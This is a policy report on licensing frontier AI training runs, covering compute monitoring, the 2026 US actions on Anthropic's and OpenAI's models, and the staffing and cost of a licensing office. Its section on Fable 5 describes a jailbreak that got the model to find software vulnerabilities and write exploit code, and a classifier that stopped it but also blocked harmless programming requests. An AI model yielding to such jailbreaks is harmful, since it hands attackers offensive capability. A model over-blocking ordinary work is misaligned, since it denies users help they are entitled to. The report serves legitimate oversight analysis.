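Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, contrasts language models with drugs. He argues that a drug's risks are complex but measurable because its chemical properties are fixed, while a language model's behavior depends on billions of parameters and an almost endless range of inputs and uses. Following his colleague Bronwyn Howell, he distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the probability of a known danger, from uncertainty, where they do not know what might go wrong. His example is hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as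 fact. If developers with full access to their models cannot eliminate it, he doubts that a government could certify a model as safe.

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Castro compares models to software and speech, which the United States does not generally make people submit for approval. He also expects approvals to become political and slow, and notes that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. Salvador's scheme, which borrows from the FAA's process, saves time by drafting the release requirements during training, but this does not shorten the wait before a run can start.

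Lyons somewhat overstates the contrast. A finished model's weights don't change unless the developer retrains it, so officials can test the exact version that will go on sale. Drugs can also surprise regulators after approval, which is why the FDA keeps collecting safety data. But his main point is sound. A trial with thousands of patients supports an estimate of what will happen to similar patients, whereas a few thousand test questions do not represent everything a determined attacker might try. Salvador largely agrees, and quotes research that finds AI poorly matched to the "large samples and well-defined risks" this kind of regulation depends on.

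Both critics were writing about approval before release. Lyons's objection applies more strongly to a training license, because officials would have to judge the behavior of a model that does not exist yet.

Officials could license a training run without certifying how the model will behave. They can judge whether thieves could steal the weights, whether the developer will run the promised tests, who will see the results, and which results will stop the run. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) similarly argues that limits on development can be written so that outsiders can verify and audit them.

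The developer could present this material as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Aviation, railways and other industries where failures can kill people use similar arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about both developing a model, which includes training it, and deploying it.

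A developer claiming that outsiders cannot copy the weights, for example, could support this with smaller claims about networks, staff access and backups. Inspectors could gather evidence on each of these before the run, but not on a claim that the model will be unable to help design a virus. The license could only require the developer to test for that ability and stop the run if it appears. Officials would also have few examples to follow, since *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

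This reply works well for security, but it only partly solves the measurement problem. Officials would have a model to test instead of a forecast, but a rule to stop when a model gains a dangerous ability is useless if the tests miss that ability.

The reply also calls into question the value of licensing individual runs, since a developer license could cover security. Only the forecast, the testing schedule and the stopping points are specific to a run. If officials cannot judge those well, a training license would delay the run and add little to a developer license.

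### Checking a run that is under way

If a license caps computation, someone has to measure how much the developer uses. When the developer rents its chips, the provider already knows who the customer is, how many chips it is renting and for how long. The provider can report this without seeing the model or its data. Salvador favors customer checks like those banks use against money laundering, partly so that officials can recognize a run split across several orders.

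He also relied on a 2023 executive order that required owners to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so a licensing law could not depend on it. The reporting limit was also too high for this purpose. It corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed, or roughly half as many at 8-bit speed. A cluster of 40,000 H100s would have been below the limit at either speed, yet could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days. Lawmakers would need to set the reporting limit with the license threshold in mind.

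Providers report chip-hours, which officials would have to convert into FLOP. Suppose a provider reports 70 million H100 hours. If the chips sustained between 30% and 50% of their rated 16-bit speed, the total could be from 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP. The report alone would not show whether a developer had exceeded a ceiling of 10^26, but officials could use it to decide when to ask for the training logs, which record the actual speed and the amount of data processed. Officials would also need to know which chip-hours went to training and which to serving customers.

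Many large developers have their own data centers, so there may be no independent provider to report on the run. Officials would then have to visit the site and compare the developer's records with other evidence, such as electricity use. Inspectors would also check that the security and testing measures required by the license were still in use, since a developer under pressure might skip some tests.

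Salvador rates undeclared training as a "shallow" problem because a very large run needs so much equipment and money that it is hard to hide. Random audits of large data centers would make detection more likely. He worries more about what happens after an approved run, when a company could quietly use a copy of the model internally or release a different version from the one officials tested.

Routine checks might not reveal this kind of deception. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators found out in 2015 when an employee disobeyed supervisors and told them. Salvador therefore recommends legal protection and rewards for AI company employees who report violations.

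### Permission to continue after an unexpected result

Under Salvador's scheme, a developer whose model scored outside the forecast range would have to revise its forecast for the rest of the run. If the new forecast was much higher, the developer would have to strengthen its security and other precautions. The board could order a pause in extreme cases, such as a model that matched the best existing ones a third of the way through training and was still improving quickly. It could also order a pause if the new forecast would probably have led it to refuse the license.

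AI companies already have internal versions of this process. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three companies' policies, which set conditions for halting development and provided for tests during training. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind's governance councils review the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to company leaders and a board committee. But companies can rewrite their own policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause development.

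Existing law leaves much of this examination to the companies. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how it meets Californian and European rules. The risk assessments it describes cover models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally (OpenAI 2026). A training license would involve officials earlier, while the developer was still changing the model.

Officials would have to decide quickly. At $2 an hour per chip, a cluster of 50,000 H100s costs $2.4 million a day. A 30-day pause, the time other departments are given to review an export application, would cost $72 million, more than half the computing cost of the 57-day run described earlier. The loss could be smaller, because a checkpoint preserves the work and the developer could use the chips for something else.

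The license could limit these pauses by stating in advance what would follow each kind of result. If a result fell within the forecast range, the developer could continue without permission. If it was above the range but the precautions could still handle it, the developer could continue while preparing a new forecast. Training would stop only if a result exceeded what the precautions could handle, and the board would then decide whether to let it resume.

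Board members would need to be familiar with the run before such a result arrived, since they could not start from nothing and finish a review within a few days. They would also have to find out whether the result was real. A surprisingly high score can come from a faulty test or from test questions that were in the training data, and repeating the test with new questions also takes time.

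## How the US government decided on individual AI models in 2026

In spring and early summer 2026, US officials intervened in the release of models from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had no licensing law to apply and no published standard for deciding which models were too dangerous. Their decisions all concerned who could use a finished model rather than whether a company could train one, but they still give some idea of how fast federal officials can judge a frontier model and how well they can explain their conclusions.

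| Model | Who acted | Authority | Evidence or reason | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | White House | None known | National security, and Anthropic's limited computing power | Unknown; objection made around the start of May | Anthropic released a successor on June 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Export-control law | A report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | 18 days, from June 12 to June 30 | Commerce withdrew the restriction after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards |
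| GPT-5.6 | White House offices, with Lutnick involved | None; a request | The model's cybersecurity abilities | About a month of previews before the launch on June 26 | Launch to about 20 companies, with general release planned within weeks |

### The objection to wider access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported that the model could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. The company set the first limit on access itself, giving the model only to 50 organizations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their software.

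*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 Mythos users on national security grounds. The White House also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. That second reason is unrelated to the model's danger. A licensing law would need to state whether officials may refuse a company because the government wants more of the product for itself.

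The article mentions no legal authority for the objection, and Anthropic had not said whether it would challenge it.

### The 18-day restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export restriction on Anthropic's most advanced models and the suspension of Claude Fable 5 were the same event. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

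On Friday, June 12, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Commerce allowed 90 minutes to comply. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

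Lutnick did not explain the security concern in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Prompted this way, Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the government feared users of Fable 5 could gain access to the abilities of Mythos 5.

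Anthropic disagreed. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but officials with access to the same models could have checked it quickly.

On June 26, Lutnick eased the restriction with a second letter, which removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong users, and that suitable safeguards were in place. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter ended the requirement for both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

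In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Even then, Mythos 5 did not become freely available, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have it.

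The dates and terms of the restriction are well established, since Anthropic announced them and journalists obtained the letters. Lutnick confirmed publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The role of Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had raised concerns with the White House before the first letter. Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee in July. He testified that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

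### How an "is informed" letter works

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, usually in private, that it now needs a license for particular transactions. Such a letter takes effect as soon as the company receives it and does not apply to competitors with similar products. Normally, BIS would instead publish a rule describing the controlled item, and the rule would apply to every company that made one.

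BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, and Nvidia received one in 2025. The letter to Anthropic was the first to restrict foreign access to a frontier AI model.

The Commerce Department's export controls on advanced AI models rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the 2018 export-control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in a country of concern, such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown found that the models' reported hacking abilities provided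 a factual basis for that risk, but called it unprecedented to apply the regulation to every foreign person in every country.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as an export, because a user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but not the weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated such remote use of software as outside its controls. A bill pending in Congress would give BIS the power to control it.

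Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers, through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules do not treat it as an export when a company in the United States gives a foreign national a finished program in machine-readable form, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is strong for ordinary users, but it doesn't help foreign employees who handle the weights, since giving them the weights probably does count as an export.

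BIS can issue such a letter with very little staff work because it does not have to define a category of models or consult the public. Most of the work comes afterwards, in this case during two and a half weeks of negotiations.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to a limited group. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the government had asked for the limited release, and the company had shared the participants' names with officials.

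Press accounts describe tighter control than that. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government individually approved about 20 companies, and that OpenAI had not expected such severe restrictions. Altman told employees in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*.

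The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick also called Altman, even though OpenAI had already shared its plans with senior officials. None of the three offices involved had a published role in approving models, so a company could not be sure whose agreement it needed.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but Commerce had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. It expected to add more companies the following week and to release the model generally within weeks.

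The government kept handling models case by case after June. It finalized its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September, news organizations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British government testers until the US had reviewed them. In October, Britain's AI minister said the country's testers were now evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

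### Who tests the models, and how long it takes

BIS did not test Fable 5. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026.

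NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that more than 40 evaluations had been completed by that date, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the model can do. An interagency group of experts called TRAINS advises on the work, and officials from other departments can take part.

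The 40 evaluations may cover fewer than 40 models, because the center may test one model several times. They also include tests of models already on sale. If the count began with the agreements of 2024, the center completed around two evaluations a month. A licensing office would need to make one or two decisions a month if it received the 18 applications a year estimated for new American base models, and more than seven a month if it received the 88 estimated under the broadest counting rule.

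The center has not published how many days its evaluations take, so the available figures come from the companies. OpenAI's preview lasted about a month, which matches the 30 days that the June executive order allows for voluntary testing. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US and British governments, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours over several weeks testing the model's safeguards. One person working full time would need about a year and a half to do 3,000 hours of testing.

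The center also writes new tests with outside companies. It and the data company Scale AI produced a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or weapons, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. By then the government had renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

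HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a news aggregator's summary, reports that one director of the center lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months. According to the article, the center has also stopped publishing assessments, and its staff report informally to the White House. If this is accurate, a licensing office could not assume that the technical advice it needed would be available or independent.

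### Fast decisions, but not many of them

Commerce resolved the Anthropic case in 18 days, less than a third of the 62 days that BIS took on an average export application in 2025. The comparison somewhat overstates how fast Commerce works, because a cabinet secretary personally attended to this case. Anthropic also had a strong incentive to fix the problem quickly, since its best models were switched off for all of its customers.

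An office that received 88 applications a year and spent 18 days on each would have about four open at any time. In June, Commerce and the White House were handling two cases at once, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Lutnick was involved in both. Senior officials could not give that much attention to four cases year-round, so permanent staff would have to make most of the decisions.

The government's technical work is harder to judge. The government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, yet Commerce restricted the model three days afterward. Perhaps the testers missed something, or the decision-makers gave their results little weight. Anthropic reports that CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, its findings give little support to the order.

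Officials can defend the order as a precaution. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, so a small gap in the safeguards could have been the first sign of a larger one. That would justify a short suspension while experts investigated. An 18-day investigation is harder to explain if, as Anthropic claims, weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report.

### No common standard and no clear appeal

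The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 but not its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities. The government relied on a request when dealing with OpenAI. Officials may have had sound reasons for treating the two companies' models differently, since the models and the evidence about them differed. Without published criteria, neither the companies nor Congress could tell whether the different treatment was justified.

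Anthropic pointed out that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, and that governments therefore have no agreed point at which to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale based on four questions:

- how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond tools that are already available
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker still needs
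- how easily someone could find the technique

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. The companies writing the scale would have their own models rated on it, so a regulator would want to set its own cut-off points.

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish its own control. Once officials knew which technical features worried them, they could list those features in an export category for items without a permanent classification, so all developers would know which features were controlled.

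A company that is refused an ordinary export license receives reasons and can appeal. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. HSF Kramer thought, probably rightly, that negotiating might well get faster results than a lawsuit, but a company in Anthropic's position has little leverage. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company called Legion with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. It asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later.

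The government made these decisions without ruling on any license application, at least in public. It told Anthropic to apply for a license in the June 12 letter, but the two later letters removed the need for one. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how BIS would handle an application for an AI model.

### Developers' complaints and officials' reasons

On the day of the order, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that Commerce had followed no such process and had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 as a short-term step, but argued that they kept the model from people who defend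 computer networks. It wanted a "repeatable process" for later releases.

Members of Congress had similar concerns. On June 18, a group of House members questioned the worldwide license requirement in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the office of Representative Sam Liccardo. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks criticized making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

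Explaining the bureau's action, Kessler said that BIS does not need other departments' formal agreement to send an "is informed" letter and had not sought an interagency review in this case. He did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He expected more rules on frontier models in time, and for now regarded the June executive order as the framework.

The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, but Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate. This approach is reasonable in an emergency nobody has planned for, but it becomes harder to defend with each new model, because officials have had more time to write down what they are looking for.

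### Which lessons apply to training

Much of the work that settled the Fable 5 case required a finished model. Anthropic ran the disputed task on other models and compared the answers, then added a filter and measured how often it worked.

The legal method would not carry over well to training runs, because export law applies when something passes to a foreigner, and training a model in an American data center need not involve one. BIS could still disrupt a run indirectly. The June letter applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and a similar letter about an unfinished model could force a developer to take some researchers off the project. That would slow the run but give officials no say over its security or testing schedule.

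The restriction on Fable 5 also left Anthropic's American staff free to use the model. According to Encode, an AI policy group, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in May that barriers to release would lengthen the time when only the developer has an advanced model. In her view, many of the most worrying risks come from use inside the company. Unlike any decision about Fable 5's customers, a training license could address those risks before they arise.

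The administrative problems would be much the same. A training license would need one office with clear authority to decide, a written standard, and technical advisers whose findings the office must consider. Developers would also need a way to challenge a refusal without needing access to the Commerce secretary. Officials would have more time, because a developer can submit its plan months before a run begins, so urgency would rarely justify leaving out the other departments.

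## The staff, money and time needed to set up a licensing office

The number of reviewers an office needs depends on how many applications it receives and how long each one takes:

staff = applications × hours per application ÷ productive hours per person

Productive hours are the hours a reviewer spends on applications. The US government pays a full-time employee for 2,080 hours a year, but some of those go to holidays, leave, training and meetings, so this estimate assumes 1,500 productive hours. If the office receives 15 applications a year and spends 4,000 hours on each, it needs 15 × 4,000 ÷ 1,500 = 40 reviewers. With 150 applications, it needs 400. Both application counts are within the earlier estimate of 13 to 192 for the United States in 2027.

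The 4,000 hours are also an assumption, equal to ten people working 40-hour weeks for ten weeks. No agency has licensed a training run, so nobody has measured how long a review takes. But the figure doesn't seem too high. Testers spent thousands of hours on Claude Fable 5's safeguards alone, and a licensing review would also have to cover the developer's forecasts and the security of its data centers.

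BIS does not measure its own work well either. GAO found that the bureau last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, when it recorded what its employees did, how often, and how long each task took. BIS meant the plan to guide its budgets for fiscal 2018 to 2022, but it stopped mentioning the plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017, and the employees who had worked on it later left. BIS now plans one year at a time, which it blames on unstable budgets. It counts applications, but those counts don't measure the hours or staff each one requires. In March 2024 BIS asked in writing for more enforcement and technical experts, but it did not give GAO the staffing model behind the request.

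Licensing offices can plan their staffing this way. The State Department's inspector general told the department's weapons export licensing office to measure how many applications its officers could handle, set a staffing level based on that, and plan how to reach it. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation as implemented.

### How much work other licenses take

BIS's published totals give a rough estimate of the staff time needed for a light review. The 218 posts in its licensing division provide about 327,000 productive hours a year, or 8.6 hours for each of the 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023. The division's staff spend less than that on a typical application, because they also write rules and classify products, but the figure leaves out the time that the Departments of Defense, Energy and State spend. At 8.6 hours each, one person could handle 150 training applications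 in a year.

Reviews of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors take far more work. The comparison below uses figures from different years, calculated in different ways, so it shows only orders of magnitude.

| Review | Staff | Time to a decision | Fee | Government hours per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export license (BIS) | 218 posts in the licensing division | 62 days on average in 2025 | None | About 9 |
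| Novel drug (FDA) | About 19,000 in the whole agency before job cuts in 2025 | Goal of 8 or 12 months | About $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 | Roughly 20,000 |
| New aircraft type (FAA) | More than 1,300 in the certification service | 5 to 9 years | None for most US applicants | 110,000 for the Boeing 737 MAX |
| New reactor design (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | About 2,800 in the whole agency in fiscal 2025 | About 3.5 years for NuScale's first small reactor | About $320 an hour, less than half that for advanced reactors | 185,000 to 280,000 |

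The drug figure is the weakest. It comes from dividing the application fee by an assumed cost of $350,000 a year per reviewer, which gives about 13 person-years. The FDA doesn't set that fee to match the cost of one review, and it also collects annual fees from drug companies.

The aircraft figure comes from the FAA's acting administrator, who told the Senate in March 2019 that agency staff had spent 110,000 hours certifying the 737 MAX. The aircraft was a new version of an existing model, and Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Two of the aircraft had crashed by then, killing 346 people, so spending many hours on a review does not guarantee that it is good.

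The Government Accountability Office reported in 2015 that an applicant paid the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) $50 million to $75 million in fees to have a new reactor design certified. The NRC charged about $270 an hour at the time. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months.

A training license should take fewer hours to review than an FAA, NRC or FDA approval. The FAA and the NRC check a complete design against a long list of detailed requirements, and the FDA examines the results of finished clinical trials. A training office would examine a plan, some trial runs and a data center. Its reviewers would also see the same few companies repeatedly, so a developer's third application should take less work than its first.

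The estimate of staff changes in direct proportion to the hours:

| Hours per application | Reviewers for 15 applications | Reviewers for 88 applications | Reviewers for 150 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 59 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 235 | 400 |
| 20,000 (roughly a drug) | 200 | 1,173 | 2,000 |
| 110,000 (the 737 MAX) | 1,100 | 6,453 | 11,000 |

A licensing office could be the size of a small law firm or several times the size of the NRC, depending on how many applications it receives and how much staff time each review takes, neither of which is known yet. The lower rows of the table are unrealistic for 88 or 150 applications because there are too few experts to hire. Lawmakers who wanted reviews that thorough would have to limit them to a few runs.

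The 4,000 hours also cover only the licensing decision. If officials spent another 1,500 hours on each run while it was under way, 15 runs would require 15 more people.

### Why an office needs spare capacity

Forty reviewers are enough for 15 applications a year only if every reviewer is always busy, and an office run that way would be very slow. Applications arrive unevenly, and the hours reviewers spend idle in a quiet month can't be saved for a busy one. Without spare capacity, the office never clears the backlog from each busy month.

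Queueing theory describes this with utilization, the share of an office's working capacity taken up by incoming cases. In the simplest queue:

average time in the system = review time ÷ (1 − utilization)

If a review takes 30 days, the average time from application to decision, including the review, is 60 days at 50% utilization, 120 days at 75% and 300 days at 90%. At 100%, the backlog grows without limit.

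This formula assumes that applications arrive at random, that one team reviews them one at a time in order of arrival, and that review times vary widely. If every review took exactly 30 days, the average at 90% utilization would be 165 days instead of 300. The formula also leaves out urgent cases that jump the queue, time spent waiting for an applicant's answers, and developers who hold back an application because they know the office is busy.

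A real office would have several teams, which shortens the wait because an application can go to whichever team is free. Suppose each team has ten reviewers. At 1,500 productive hours a year each, they need about 97 days to put 4,000 hours into one application. The standard formula for a queue with several servers, known as Erlang C, gives these results for 15 applications a year:

| Reviewers | Utilization | Average wait before review starts | Average time to a decision |
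|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (4 teams) | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 50 (5 teams) | 80% | 54 days | 151 days |
| 60 (6 teams) | 67% | 14 days | 111 days |
| 80 (8 teams) | 50% | 1 day | 99 days |

Adding a sixth team cuts the wait by 40 days, while adding two more saves only about another 12. Sixty reviewers would therefore be a sensible size for this office, 50% more than the first formula gives.

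A larger office needs proportionately less spare capacity, because busy and quiet periods partly cancel out across more teams. For 150 applications, 440 reviewers, only 10% more than the minimum, would keep the average wait to about 10 days.

Even these figures are optimistic if developers tend to file together. They might, because they receive a new generation of chips at about the same time or because one company's announcement prompts competitors to start runs. Suppose four developers file on the same day and the office has one team that takes 30 days per review. It would decide the applications on days 30, 60, 90 and 120, an average wait of 75 days. If no one else applied that year, the team would be busy for only a third of the year, and the simplest formula would give an average wait of 45 days.

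Dividing the team's time equally among the four applications would be fairer, but all four decisions would then come on about day 120. The last developer would gain nothing and the others would wait longer. Low average utilization is therefore weak evidence that an office with few applicants can respond quickly.

### What the office would cost

IFP, a think tank, estimates that one technical employee at the US government's AI testing center costs about $350,000 a year. It multiplied a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, by 1.8 to cover benefits and overhead. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received $191 million in fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov, which comes to a similar figure of about $326,000 for each of its 585 funded posts.

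At $350,000 each, 60 reviewers would cost $21 million. IFP's budget also includes roughly one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, 10% for overhead, and then 10% for contractors and 8% for computing. With these costs added, and one support employee for every eight reviewers, the total comes to about $31 million a year, or $2 million per application. The larger office with 440 reviewers would cost about $225 million a year, or $1.5 million per application.

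These sums are small compared with the cost of the training runs. The smaller office would add about 1.5% to the $140 million cost estimated earlier for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

### Government AI offices today

No government has an office that licenses individual frontier AI training runs, but three existing agencies employ people who could do some of the work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and writes standards, the UK's AI Security Institute tests models and does research, and the EU AI Office supervises developers under the AI Act.

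| Office | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| US center (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | No published headcount; probably 20 to 35 | $10 million a year, plus a temporary $10 million loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | £66 million a year, plus £120 million newly announced |
| EU AI Office | 145, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance | No comparable figure |

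The US headcount is estimated from IFP's costs, which include contractors and computing. At those costs, $10 million pays for about 22 people, and the $15 million available in fiscal 2026 pays for about 33. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the US center, which is consistent with that range. If the US center stopped all its other work, it could complete about 7 to 11 reviews a year, at 4,000 hours each.

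The center lost two directors in 2026, and the head of its parent agency now runs it as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Losing three experienced people would hurt an office this small more than it would hurt BIS.

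A larger budget for CAISI has some support in Congress. The president's request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million, close to the $26 million IFP considers the minimum for a useful center. IFP estimates that all the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to the center would cost $84 million, not including licensing. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody yet knew exactly what the center would need. Transformer also cites a House procedural rule that kept the bill from exceeding $20 million.

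Britain's AI Security Institute has enough technical staff for 15 reviews a year, but only if most of them stopped doing research. The government's extra £120 million, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), could pay for many more people, but the announcement doesn't give the period the money covers. The institute has no power to license or fine anyone.

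The EU AI Office has been able to fine developers since August 2026, but the unit that supervises them had only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the Commission had proposed 38 more employees for the office, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That would be more than four times the present unit, and the EU system doesn't require officials to approve each training run in advance.

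### Hiring reviewers

Funding alone won't fill these posts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people qualified to test AI models can easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. IFP suggests using special authorities for scientific posts at the center's parent agency to pay senior researchers above the ordinary federal limit. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill that would widen the government's power to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows.

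The EU AI Office has also had trouble hiring. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two hiring rounds, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office then had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of that year, for a total of about 160. In July 2026 it had only 145. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article, blames the slow recruitment largely on the EU's rigid pay scales.

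Kratsios favors "tours of duty", in which experts work for the government for a limited time. Someone may accept a lower salary for two years but not for a career. Tours also mean constant turnover. If every reviewer in the 60-person office stayed two years, the office would have to replace 30 a year. If each newcomer needed four months to become useful, the office would lose the equivalent of 10 reviewers, and the average wait before a review would rise from 14 days to 54, according to the table above.

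Reviewers who handle intelligence about foreign attackers would also need security clearances. A top-secret clearance can take more than six months and generally requires US citizenship, which rules out many AI researchers. The office could give new hires unclassified work while they wait for clearance, but only if it separated classified from unclassified work better than BIS has.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in licensing training runs than in export licensing, because the people who understand frontier training best have usually worked for one of the applicants. Federal law generally bars officials from decisions that affect their own investments, and ethics rules usually bar them from working on a former employer's cases for a year. A researcher with OpenAI shares would have to sell them or stay out of OpenAI's applications, and perhaps its competitors' as well. If five companies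 file equal numbers of applications, a reviewer barred from one company's cases can't work on a fifth of the total, whereas the same restriction would hardly matter in an office with thousands of applicants.

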